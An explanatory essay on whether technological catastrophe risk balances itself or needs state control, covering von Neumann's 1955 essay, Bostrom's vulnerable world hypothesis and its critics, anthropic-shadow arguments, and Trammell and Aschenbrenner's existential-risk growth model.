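# Whether technological risk is self-balancing or must be managed by the nation-state

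## Whether progress adds risk and who can control it

Technological risk is the danger that people's own inventions will harm them. Most of it is ordinary, such as boiler explosions and the side effects of drugs. A small literature in philosophy, economics and security studies deals with inventions that could each kill a large share of humanity or all of it. Its writers disagree about what limits such dangers. Some think a technological civilisation is self-balancing, meaning that its dangers provoke responses that reduce them without central direction. Others think only a national government can control certain dangers. Still others think national governments are too small to control them or too dangerous to be trusted to do so.

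Engineering pathogens can create dangers that the researchers never intended. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus for mice, as a form of pest control, made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) notes in *Existential Risks* that this virus does not affect people, but that a similar change might well make human smallpox deadlier. He adds that the results were soon published for anyone to read.

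The same growing skill with genes also yields cures and vaccines. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) treat the dangers and the defences as features of one state of technology. A society in which many people can engineer a pathogen may also spot a new disease early and develop a vaccine for it. Whether that society is safer on balance depends on whether the dangers or the defences grow faster, and Bostrom saw no guarantee that the defences would keep up.

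Nobody knows precisely how large this danger is. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, relies on a forecasting tournament in which participants estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity (roughly eighty million people) within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 4 per cent among "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on short-term questions, and 10.25 per cent among experts in the relevant fields. Both groups gave slightly lower estimates for an equally deadly non-engineered pathogen, at 3.62 and 8.14 per cent.

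### Two questions that come apart

Whether further progress raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe is a separate question from who, if anyone, can reduce that chance, though the two are easily confused. Optimists about progress do not consistently want governments out of the way, nor do pessimists consistently want governments in charge.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological development will often lower the total risk of extinction. A main reason they give is that richer societies will pay more for safety, so that growth "hastens the day when regulation is severe". In their model, a planner gives up consumption to buy safety, which can produce what they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, on which risk first rises and then falls as society grows richer. They distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto they read as perhaps opposing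 any large sacrifice for safety. People who favour progress can therefore disagree completely about the role of the state. There is some evidence for the turn towards safety. Clancy lists the rising share of research spending that goes to health, and the sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules. The second trend is at least partly the result of government action.

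The mathematician John von Neumann thought progress was making the world less stable, and he expected that once new means of destruction became possible, someone would exploit them, nations included. Bostrom is as worried as von Neumann was but still looks to government for a solution. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* conjectures that at some level of technology devastation becomes very likely unless policing and global governance grow far stronger, and it suggests that such changes may be the only general way to stabilise civilisation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, weighs the danger of a global state's monopoly on power. This objection is about control, so a person could accept it in full and still agree with Bostrom that the technology is dangerous.

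Separating the two questions also matters when weighing evidence. If deaths from some hazard have fallen for fifty years, that bears on whether progress adds risk. But it doesn't show whether regulators, insurers, engineers or luck brought the deaths down, so it cannot by itself settle who should be in charge of the next hazard.

### Von Neumann's essay of 1955

Von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* appeared in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955, when he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. It is short but already contains much of the later debate.

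He first explained why industrialisation had been survivable so far. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, there was always room to expand. Operations spread over larger areas, political units grew to match, and the expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created. He attributed this to human reaction times and habits, which barely change, so faster machines mostly enlarge the territory an undertaking covers in a given time rather than shorten the undertaking. Expansion had therefore been a kind of self-balancing mechanism, but it was limited by the size of the earth, and he thought the world had nearly reached that limit. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to be viable military units. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons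 of 1900.

His other case, besides weapons, was deliberate control of the climate, for instance by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over ice fields so that they reflect less sunlight and melt. He estimated that this would take about as much investment as building a railway system. Measures in the Arctic might then determine the weather in temperate countries, and every nation's affairs would merge with every other's. The knowledge behind even the most constructive scheme could also be used for climatic warfare.

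People now call knowledge or equipment "dual use" when it can serve both beneficial and destructive ends. Von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He cited military secrecy as evidence. Officials who tried to separate classified science from open science succeeded for perhaps five years, and he guessed that a division of civilian research into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten.

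This is why he rejected bans on particular technologies. A ban would have to last and hold worldwide, because any country that broke it might gain a military edge. But an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world had already resolved its international conflicts, and the ban would then add little protection. He also did not think an industrial civilisation would accept such restraint before the disasters had happened. He preferred the abolition of war but doubted that fear would achieve it, since revulsion at war after 1918 had lasted barely twenty years.

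That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made from day to day or year to year. He did not say who should make them. He called for new political forms but described none, and on the question of control he mostly ruled out candidates.

Von Neumann's specific predictions have not aged well. Energy did not become free within a few decades, as he thought it might, and nobody controls the climate, though he did warn that most first guesses about such changes are wrong. His general argument has lasted better. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) applies it to technology as a whole and adds a concern that matters for control. Von Neumann worried mainly about what nations would do to one another, whereas Nielsen expects deeper understanding of nature to give destructive power to individuals and small groups.

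Two objections to von Neumann seem right. Clancy points out that von Neumann conceded that separation could succeed for several years, and those years could be valuable if much better defences are on the way, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. The second objection is to von Neumann's hopeful ending, which says that humanity has faced similar tests and seems to have "a congenital ability to come through". According to Bostrom, almost nothing before the mid-twentieth century could have ended the species, so the earlier tests were not that similar. Von Neumann may not have believed the ending himself, since Bostrom relays a report that von Neumann considered nuclear war "absolutely certain" and expected everyone to die in it.

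### Why people leave dangers in place

None of this explains why sensible people would fail to look after their own safety. Economics has two concepts that help.

A laboratory that runs a risky experiment gets the credit if it succeeds, but if a virus escapes, nearly all of the harm falls on strangers. Economists call this harm an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Even a well-meaning laboratory will accept more risk than everyone affected would have agreed to if it gives more weight to its own gains and losses than to other people's.

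The other concept, the public good, applies to protection. Monitoring a city's wastewater can reveal a new epidemic early, and the warning benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Markets supply too little of such goods because each person does better by letting someone else pay. Bostrom describes reductions in existential risk as *global* public goods. National governments therefore face the same problem as markets, since a country that pays for the world's safety bears the whole cost and receives a fraction of the benefit.

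### Adding danger up over time

Arguments about direction need a way to compare a brief, large danger with a small, lasting one. The usual tool is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply it to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The hazard rate added up over a period is the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

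In his 2007 review of climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year. The figure is often cited, but nobody has measured the real rate. Over a century, it gives X = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The chance of survival is then e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, which leaves about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. This is less than 10 per cent because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes carry a yearly extinction risk below one in 870,000, so a rate of 0.1 per cent would make human activity at least 870 times as dangerous as nature.

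If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 per cent a year for a thousand years, X reaches 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 63 per cent. If the rate never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain, even at a low rate. But if the rate halves every century, the centuries add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to X, the total never exceeds 0.2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 per cent.

This sum includes two kinds of risk. State risk, where "state" means a condition rather than a government, comes from having a technology in the world and accrues with time. The American and Russian nuclear arsenals are an example, because a war might start in any year that the missiles remain in place. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from developing something new and accrues with each advance. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.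 That was physically impossible, but given what people knew beforehand, the test was a real gamble. The risk ended as soon as the bomb went off, and waiting five years to run the test would not have made it five times as large.

The distinction between state risk and step risk matters for how fast technology should advance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies it to AI. Slower research spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, although the extra months also give safety research time to reduce both. Someone worried mainly about arsenals therefore has a reason to hurry through the dangerous period that someone worried mainly about untested inventions lacks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop the point about state risk in the December 2025 revision of their paper. They argue that standing still is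 not safe if any risky technology already exists, and they find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero.

### What "self-balancing" has to mean

The claim that technological risk balances itself cannot be tested if its supporters count every avoided disaster as evidence for it and every disaster that happens as a lesson learned. To make the claim testable, they have to name a response and show that the danger itself triggers that response, and that the response is fast and strong enough to balance the risk.

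"Society will adapt" is too vague to test, unlike a specific prediction such as "Drug companies will have a vaccine on sale within a year of an outbreak."

A hazard that shrinks because some unrelated technology got cheaper is not self-balancing, because the danger did not trigger the change and there is no reason to expect the same luck next time. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model does respond to danger, but the planner is a central authority, so the falling risk is not self-balancing in the sense used here, even though growth makes the fall possible. Some dangers may prompt no response at all, because people can see a danger without having a motive to reduce it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors racing to deploy a very powerful AI. The catastrophe would hurt all of them, so the harm appears in every racer's payoff and cancels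 out of the condition that determines when they deploy. A bigger catastrophe therefore doesn't slow anyone down in the model. The paper also cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which people grow more impatient as existential risk rises and invest less in reducing it. These are models, and a racer who believed that waiting would make the catastrophe less likely could behave differently.

How quickly people must respond depends on the hazard. Von Neumann closed his essay by asking whether people could make the required adjustments "with the necessary speed". In a separate piece on atomic defence, he argued that having an answer to each of an enemy's fifty tricks is useless unless the answer comes almost at the instant of the trick. Bostrom argues that nobody gets to learn from a first existential catastrophe, so the response must come before it, prompted by a warning or a smaller accident.

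The strength of a response is easy to overlook, because a response can reduce risk without reducing it enough. Vaccination against the altered mousepox saved only half the mice. Over the very long run, even a steadily falling hazard rate may not be enough. If the rate falls only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, halving each time that time doubles, the cumulative risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula still grows without limit, and the catastrophe eventually happens.

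## Four ways a new technology could devastate civilisation

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that some inventions might overwhelm every self-correcting response. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one, which he attributes to luck rather than care. People can't un-invent things, so the current strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ball.

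### Easy nukes

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough to make one.

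Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to close the physics departments, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. One of them might then have shared the secret with a colleague to show off, or published it because they believed the public deserved to know. As the number of people able to publish grows, the chance that at least one does so approaches certainty, even if nearly all of them think it unwise.

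Confiscating the materials would hardly have worked better, since metal is everywhere and broken glass would have lain around for a long time. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, and the police may execute anyone who has banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb. The danger returns once the survivors' descendants relearn how to make glass and electricity.

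Real nuclear weapons are hard to build mainly because fissile material is hard to get, which nobody could have known in 1933. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. One large American thermonuclear bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars.

### The hypothesis and the "semi-anarchic default condition"

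Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, or something equally bad. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity. He chose a threshold below extinction because people might reasonably accept drastic measures to prevent disasters much smaller than that.

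The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, which Bostrom describes by three features:

- **Weak preventive policing.** No state can reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Even well-run states have murders.
- **Weak global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are involved.
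- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Even if the hypothesis is true, civilisation may survive, because people could change these conditions. Bostrom thinks that stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and that changing people's motives would only partly protect civilisation, so he focuses mainly on surveillance and global governance as solutions. He divides the dangers into four types, which differ in who does the damage and why.

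### Type 1: mass destruction made easy

A type 1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. A technology that does more damage per attack can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become far more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

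Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. If a billion people have the means, a rate of one in a million gives 1,000 attackers. To reach the 15 per cent threshold in a world of about eight billion people, they would have to kill 1.2 billion, or 1.2 million each, roughly the population of a large city. If only a million people had the means, the same rate would give one attacker.

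Bostrom argues that halving the residual would reduce the danger by much less than half, because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. One person might be able to use it to kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. There are four such steps between a million deaths and roughly ten billion. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed to cause it lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step, or about 7.5 per cent of the range, which fits his estimate that the risk would fall by 5 or 10 per cent.

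Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, estimates how long a civilisation would survive if individuals could end it. He calls the number of people able to do so E, and the yearly chance that any one of them does so P. When P is small, the hazard rate is about E × P, and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. As a rough guide to E, he searched for scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found almost 180,000 people who had written five or more. If all of them had the means, the median survival time would be about four years with P at one in a million, or about 3,900 years with P at one in a billion.

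These numbers depend heavily on P, which nobody has measured. Sotos assumes that every attempt succeeds and acknowledges that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. Multiplying E by a general-population rate also assumes that people with the means to attack are as likely to be willing as anyone else. Years of scientific training might deter or screen out some would-be attackers, but not if the technology became easy enough for amateurs to use.

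Punishment cannot deter attackers who don't mind dying, so a self-correcting response would have to make their attacks fail. Fear of engineered diseases could create demand for fast vaccines and better protective equipment, which companies might supply without central direction. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) suggests a much grimmer possibility, that a smaller catastrophe might halt technological progress before anyone could cause a larger one. According to the paper, this would fail if the means of attack spread very quickly, because many small catastrophes could then happen at once and add up to a global one.

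### Type 2a: incentives for the powerful to destroy

In a type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have ordinary reasons to do so, such as fear of an enemy. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike", in which the nuclear power that attacks first survives more or less intact.

Deterrence is the self-correcting response here, and it worked at least in part during the Cold War. The American and Soviet arsenals together eventually reached about 70,000 warheads. Each government feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack, so each decided, with no higher authority directing it, to put missiles on submarines that the other could not easily find. By the mid-1960s, both could retaliate after being hit, which greatly reduced the incentive to strike first.

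However, the nuclear balance depended on submarines being hard to find. If both sides had been able to track them easily and neither could detect a missile launch, each would have had reason to attack first. The balance may have been less secure than people thought. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were.

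Scholars disagree about how much luck the superpowers needed to avoid nuclear war. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that they had a less than even chance of avoiding it. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger was very low throughout. The peace is therefore some evidence that deterrence works, but not that it would still work with a technology that favoured the attacker. Better relations would also help, since the option of a safe first strike would be much less worrying between countries that got along like Finland and Sweden. Bostrom considers improving relations between a few governments more achievable than reforming almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

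### Type 2b: small harms that add up

In a type 2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom imagines a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases. The world might then face warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, even though each driver or factory would still contribute almost nothing.

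He also imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many people. If people became more altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, this would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

The risk could correct itself if visible damage led customers to avoid the harmful activity and inventors to look for cheaper and cleaner substitutes. But most of the harm each person causes falls on others, so their own share of it gives them little reason to stop. The damage may also come too late to serve as a warning. In one of Bostrom's variations, greenhouse gases build up for years with little visible effect before temperatures rise sharply.

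The ozone layer is a more hopeful case. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty between governments, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying it. This shows that people can solve such a problem, but not that they can do so without central direction.

### Type 0: the hidden accident

In a type 0 vulnerability, people adopt a technology after ordinary checks, believing that its benefits outweigh its harms, and a danger they missed devastates civilisation. This can happen without bad motives or conflict.

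The self-correcting response is caution, which is in the experimenters' own interest because a catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else. When Edward Teller worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not.

But calculations can be wrong. American scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two main lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. The other, lithium-7, contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists got this calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere.

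A country racing an enemy might knowingly run a dangerous experiment, as the United States might have done for fear of a German bomb. Bostrom classifies this as type 2a, because the problem is the rivalry. His clearer example of type 0 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists' analyses give this a negligible chance, but he thinks a hidden flaw in the analysis is much more likely than such bad luck.

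### Whether destruction is getting easier

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the common belief that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of the examples people cite, which include guns, bombs, germs, planes and computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that weapons had become more lethal extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg added that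 the heavier weapons need large support teams, and he found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

This is a good objection to forecasts that extend a supposed trend. Shovelain and Turchin, for example, assume that the number of people able to cause a global catastrophe grows exponentially. In one version of their model, the cumulative chance of catastrophe rises from about 5 to 99 per cent in eight years. It rises that fast because they assume this growth, which Hanson says nobody has shown.

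A black ball could, however, arrive without a preceding trend. A chart of the damage done by lone attackers would have looked much the same in 1932 whether or not easy nukes were possible. Hanson's objection also mainly concerns type 1, but the weapons of powerful states did become far more destructive, as Sandberg's own comparison shows.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause. That is a reason to be careful when basing policies on the hypothesis, but it does not affect whether the hypothesis is true.

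### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed instructions that could end humanity or do catastrophic damage and that would be nearly impossible to govern. To show how one could go unsuspected, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But someone with a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the magnesium alight, and the fire could spread across the sands because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. The inhabitants would find this idea absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry.

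Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, and an imaginary planet can't show that such a recipe exists on Earth. But the example illustrates how a danger can seem implausible merely because people don't yet understand it. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". On this view, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic default condition. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it.

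Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern every technology that people might invent. Inventing a cheap way to wipe out humanity would refute the friendly view, but nobody would benefit. Nielsen still thinks evidence can make either view more or less plausible. He points to fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons as dangers that people probably could not have predicted before they encountered them.

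### Inventions that disarm other inventions

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok objects that if each ball's colour is fixed and every draw is independent, no invention can make a later one safer. He points out that dangerous technologies can have "technological antidotes". Cheap and effective vaccines could turn an engineered virus from a black ball into a grey one. Explosion-resistant buildings, or transport that let people live far apart, could limit the damage from easy nukes.

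Bostrom accepts part of this. He says a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable, and suggests improving the metaphor by tying some of the balls together. Nielsen likewise came to think that recipes for ruin depend on more than the laws of physics. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends on people's existing immunity, and fire is less dangerous in a city with firefighters and fire-resistant materials.

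Tabarrok concludes that if every black ball has an antidote, it is safer to draw many balls at once, because a black ball and its antidote may then come out together. The benefit is smaller than it sounds. Suppose an urn holds a hundred balls, including one black ball and its only antidote. Drawing one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If people draw ten at a time, the two come out together about 9 per cent of the time, and the black ball still comes first about 45 per cent of the time. To cut that to 25 per cent, people would have to draw about half the urn at once.

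The argument also depends on every danger having an antidote. Tabarrok infers this from the assumption that a civilisation with all possible technologies would be safe, but that assumption is close to what the two sides disagree about. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons. An antidote must also be distributed in time. Sotos points out that a remedy for a new pathogen might have to reach billions of people before the disease takes hold.

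### What past survival proves

Humanity has survived all its inventions so far, but that does not guarantee that future ones will be safe. One argument for their safety is that if there were an easy way to destroy the world, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen discusses this argument using ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. The Earth's water has had billions of years to fall into such a state and has not done so. This is weak evidence about what a deliberate search might find, because water molecules have so many possible arrangements that only a tiny fraction have occurred by chance, and a scientist who understood water would not search at random.

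Another difficulty is that only survivors can look back. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, uses a simple model to argue that this makes people underestimate danger. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such histories, people survive in 55: the 50 without a catastrophe and 5 of the 50 with one. Survivors who estimated the risk from how often catastrophes appear in these 55 histories would put it at about 9 per cent instead of 50. This supposed bias is known as the anthropic shadow, after the title of a 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom.

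Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record is not biased in this way. Survivors do see fewer catastrophes, but their survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel out. Trammell gave an example in an online discussion that Eli Rose started about the paper. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 50 or 10 per cent, and both seem equally likely. Out of 100 worlds of each kind, 50 of the riskier ones and 90 of the safer ones reach the second year. People alive in that year should therefore lower the probability they give to the higher risk from 50 per cent to 50/140, or about 36 per cent. If the daily chance of rain were equally likely to be 50 or 10 per cent, one dry day would justify the same change.

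Other participants pointed out that the answer can change if there are many inhabited planets, depending on how people should reason about their own place among all observers. In Lukas Finnveden's example, it changed only from about 36 to 39 per cent. Thomas and Trammell seem to be right that survival counts as evidence of safety.

It may not be strong evidence, though. Suppose someone in 1945 had thought the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Eighty years without one should lower their credence in the higher figure only from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent.

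That calculation concerns an existing technology, and the record is even less informative about inventions nobody has made yet. Tabarrok suggests there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. He doesn't explain the figure, but an estimate based on past inventions would be reliable only if they were a fair sample of future ones. Most past inventions could not have killed a billion people however anyone used them, so their safety is poor evidence about engineered viruses.

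## Growth models in which risk rises and then falls

Because past inventions are poor evidence about future ones, some economists have turned to models of how technology, wealth and danger might affect one another. They can use these models to work out what would have to be true for the danger to eventually shrink, but not whether it will.

*Existential Risk and Growth* contains the most developed of these models. Aschenbrenner wrote an early version alone, around 2020. He and Trammell rebuilt it for a December 2024 paper, which they revised in December 2025. They add one element to the model at a time, so it is fairly easy to see where each conclusion comes from.

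### Danger that depends only on technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a world without safety policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising. Each level therefore adds to cumulative risk an amount equal to its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends at that level.

Suppose a society is passing through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, it adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, which is about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and adds only 0.05, or about a 4.9 per cent chance. In symbols, cumulative risk is

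X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances when it reaches that level. More speed at any level means less risk from that level.

People who lived through such a speed-up might think it was making the world more dangerous, and for a while they would be right, because it would bring the higher hazard of the next stage sooner. But they would have reached that stage anyway. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude from this that someone who cares only about the next few decades may have a reason to slow technology down, while someone who cares about the whole future does not.

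All this helps only if the hazard eventually falls fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary speed-up can't change that. A permanent speed-up sometimes can, by making the hazard fall faster. Suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls as 1/t and cumulative risk grows without limit, but if technology grows with the square of time, the hazard falls as 1/t² and cumulative risk stays finite.

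Stopping, on the other hand, keeps the hazard at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the rest of the century again, including its nuclear standoffs. If that happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end badly.

None of this gives a reason to expect safety at the end. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people who believe in a "time of perils", a limited period of high risk followed by lasting safety, mostly assert it without much defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree, and write that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, someone who speeds it up for safety's sake is relying on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

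### When one field speeds up alone

The result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where this condition fails, in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)². The factor might represent treaties and institutions that develop at the same pace however fast technology advances.

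If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If technology speeds up and grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite, so the chance of survival is zero.

This is a serious restriction because hardly anyone can speed up everything at once, and a government or company usually speeds up a particular field. Faster work on engineering pathogens would not shorten a dangerous period if vaccines and disease monitoring advanced no faster than before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccine technology while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would. Their theorem about overall speed is not an argument against this approach, which is called differential technological development.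 In an appendix, they add that the theorem doesn't cover subsidies for a risky technology that nobody would otherwise have invented.

### Paying for safety

To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner introduce a planner, a single decision-maker who chooses how much consumption society gives up for safety. Giving up consumption can mean spending money on something like pandemic detection, or banning a profitable but risky way of producing things. The hazard rate is now

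δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

Here A is the level of technology, measured by how much society could consume if it ignored safety. Society consumes a share x of that amount, so x = 1 means no sacrifice and x = 0.9 means giving up a tenth. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard. The exponent α determines how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β determines how strongly sacrifice lowers it.

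The simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and the planner leaves x unchanged, the hazard doubles. If the planner halves x and technology stays the same, the hazard falls to a quarter of its original level. If both changes happen together, consumption stays the same and the hazard halves.

This works only because β is larger than α, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. If β were no larger than α, a society could put every gain from progress into safety without becoming any safer. It could survive only by letting consumption shrink towards nothing, which they regard as another way of destroying civilisation. They have reasons for this assumption, but it comes close to assuming that a society can make itself safer by spending more on safety.

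Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version ties risk to consumption, when the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If those risks don't come from consumption, he sees no strong reason to expect a richer society to reduce them.

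Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their new model withstands this criticism. They are partly right, because technology now raises the hazard directly, but the planner can still cancel the effect by giving up consumption. This assumption seems reasonable for nuclear reactors, which do no harm until someone builds them and which an authority can forbid. It is much less clear for a method of making a pathogen that a lone attacker could use at home, since the attacker would not follow the planner's instructions. Thorstad's objection therefore still leaves doubt about whether β exceeds α for the technologies that matter most.

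### Why richer societies give up more

Economists use γ (gamma) to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. With γ = 1 it halves, and with γ = 1.5 it falls to about 35 per cent of what it was.

A rich society therefore loses less when it gives up a given amount of consumption, and its members have better lives to protect. In the simulation, a year of life is now worth about four times a year's consumption, close to an estimate of five for the United States in 2019. Under the utility function that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, this ratio rises to ten once consumption has quadrupled, which takes about 70 years at 2 per cent growth. People would then give up two and a half times as large a share of their consumption for the same small reduction in the risk of dying.

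While society is poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, she starts to cut x, and the hazard begins to fall. This is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean up. This pattern doesn't require the planner to care much about the distant future. In the simulation, she discounts future well-being by 2 per cent a year, so well-being a century from now counts about 14 per cent as much as well-being today.

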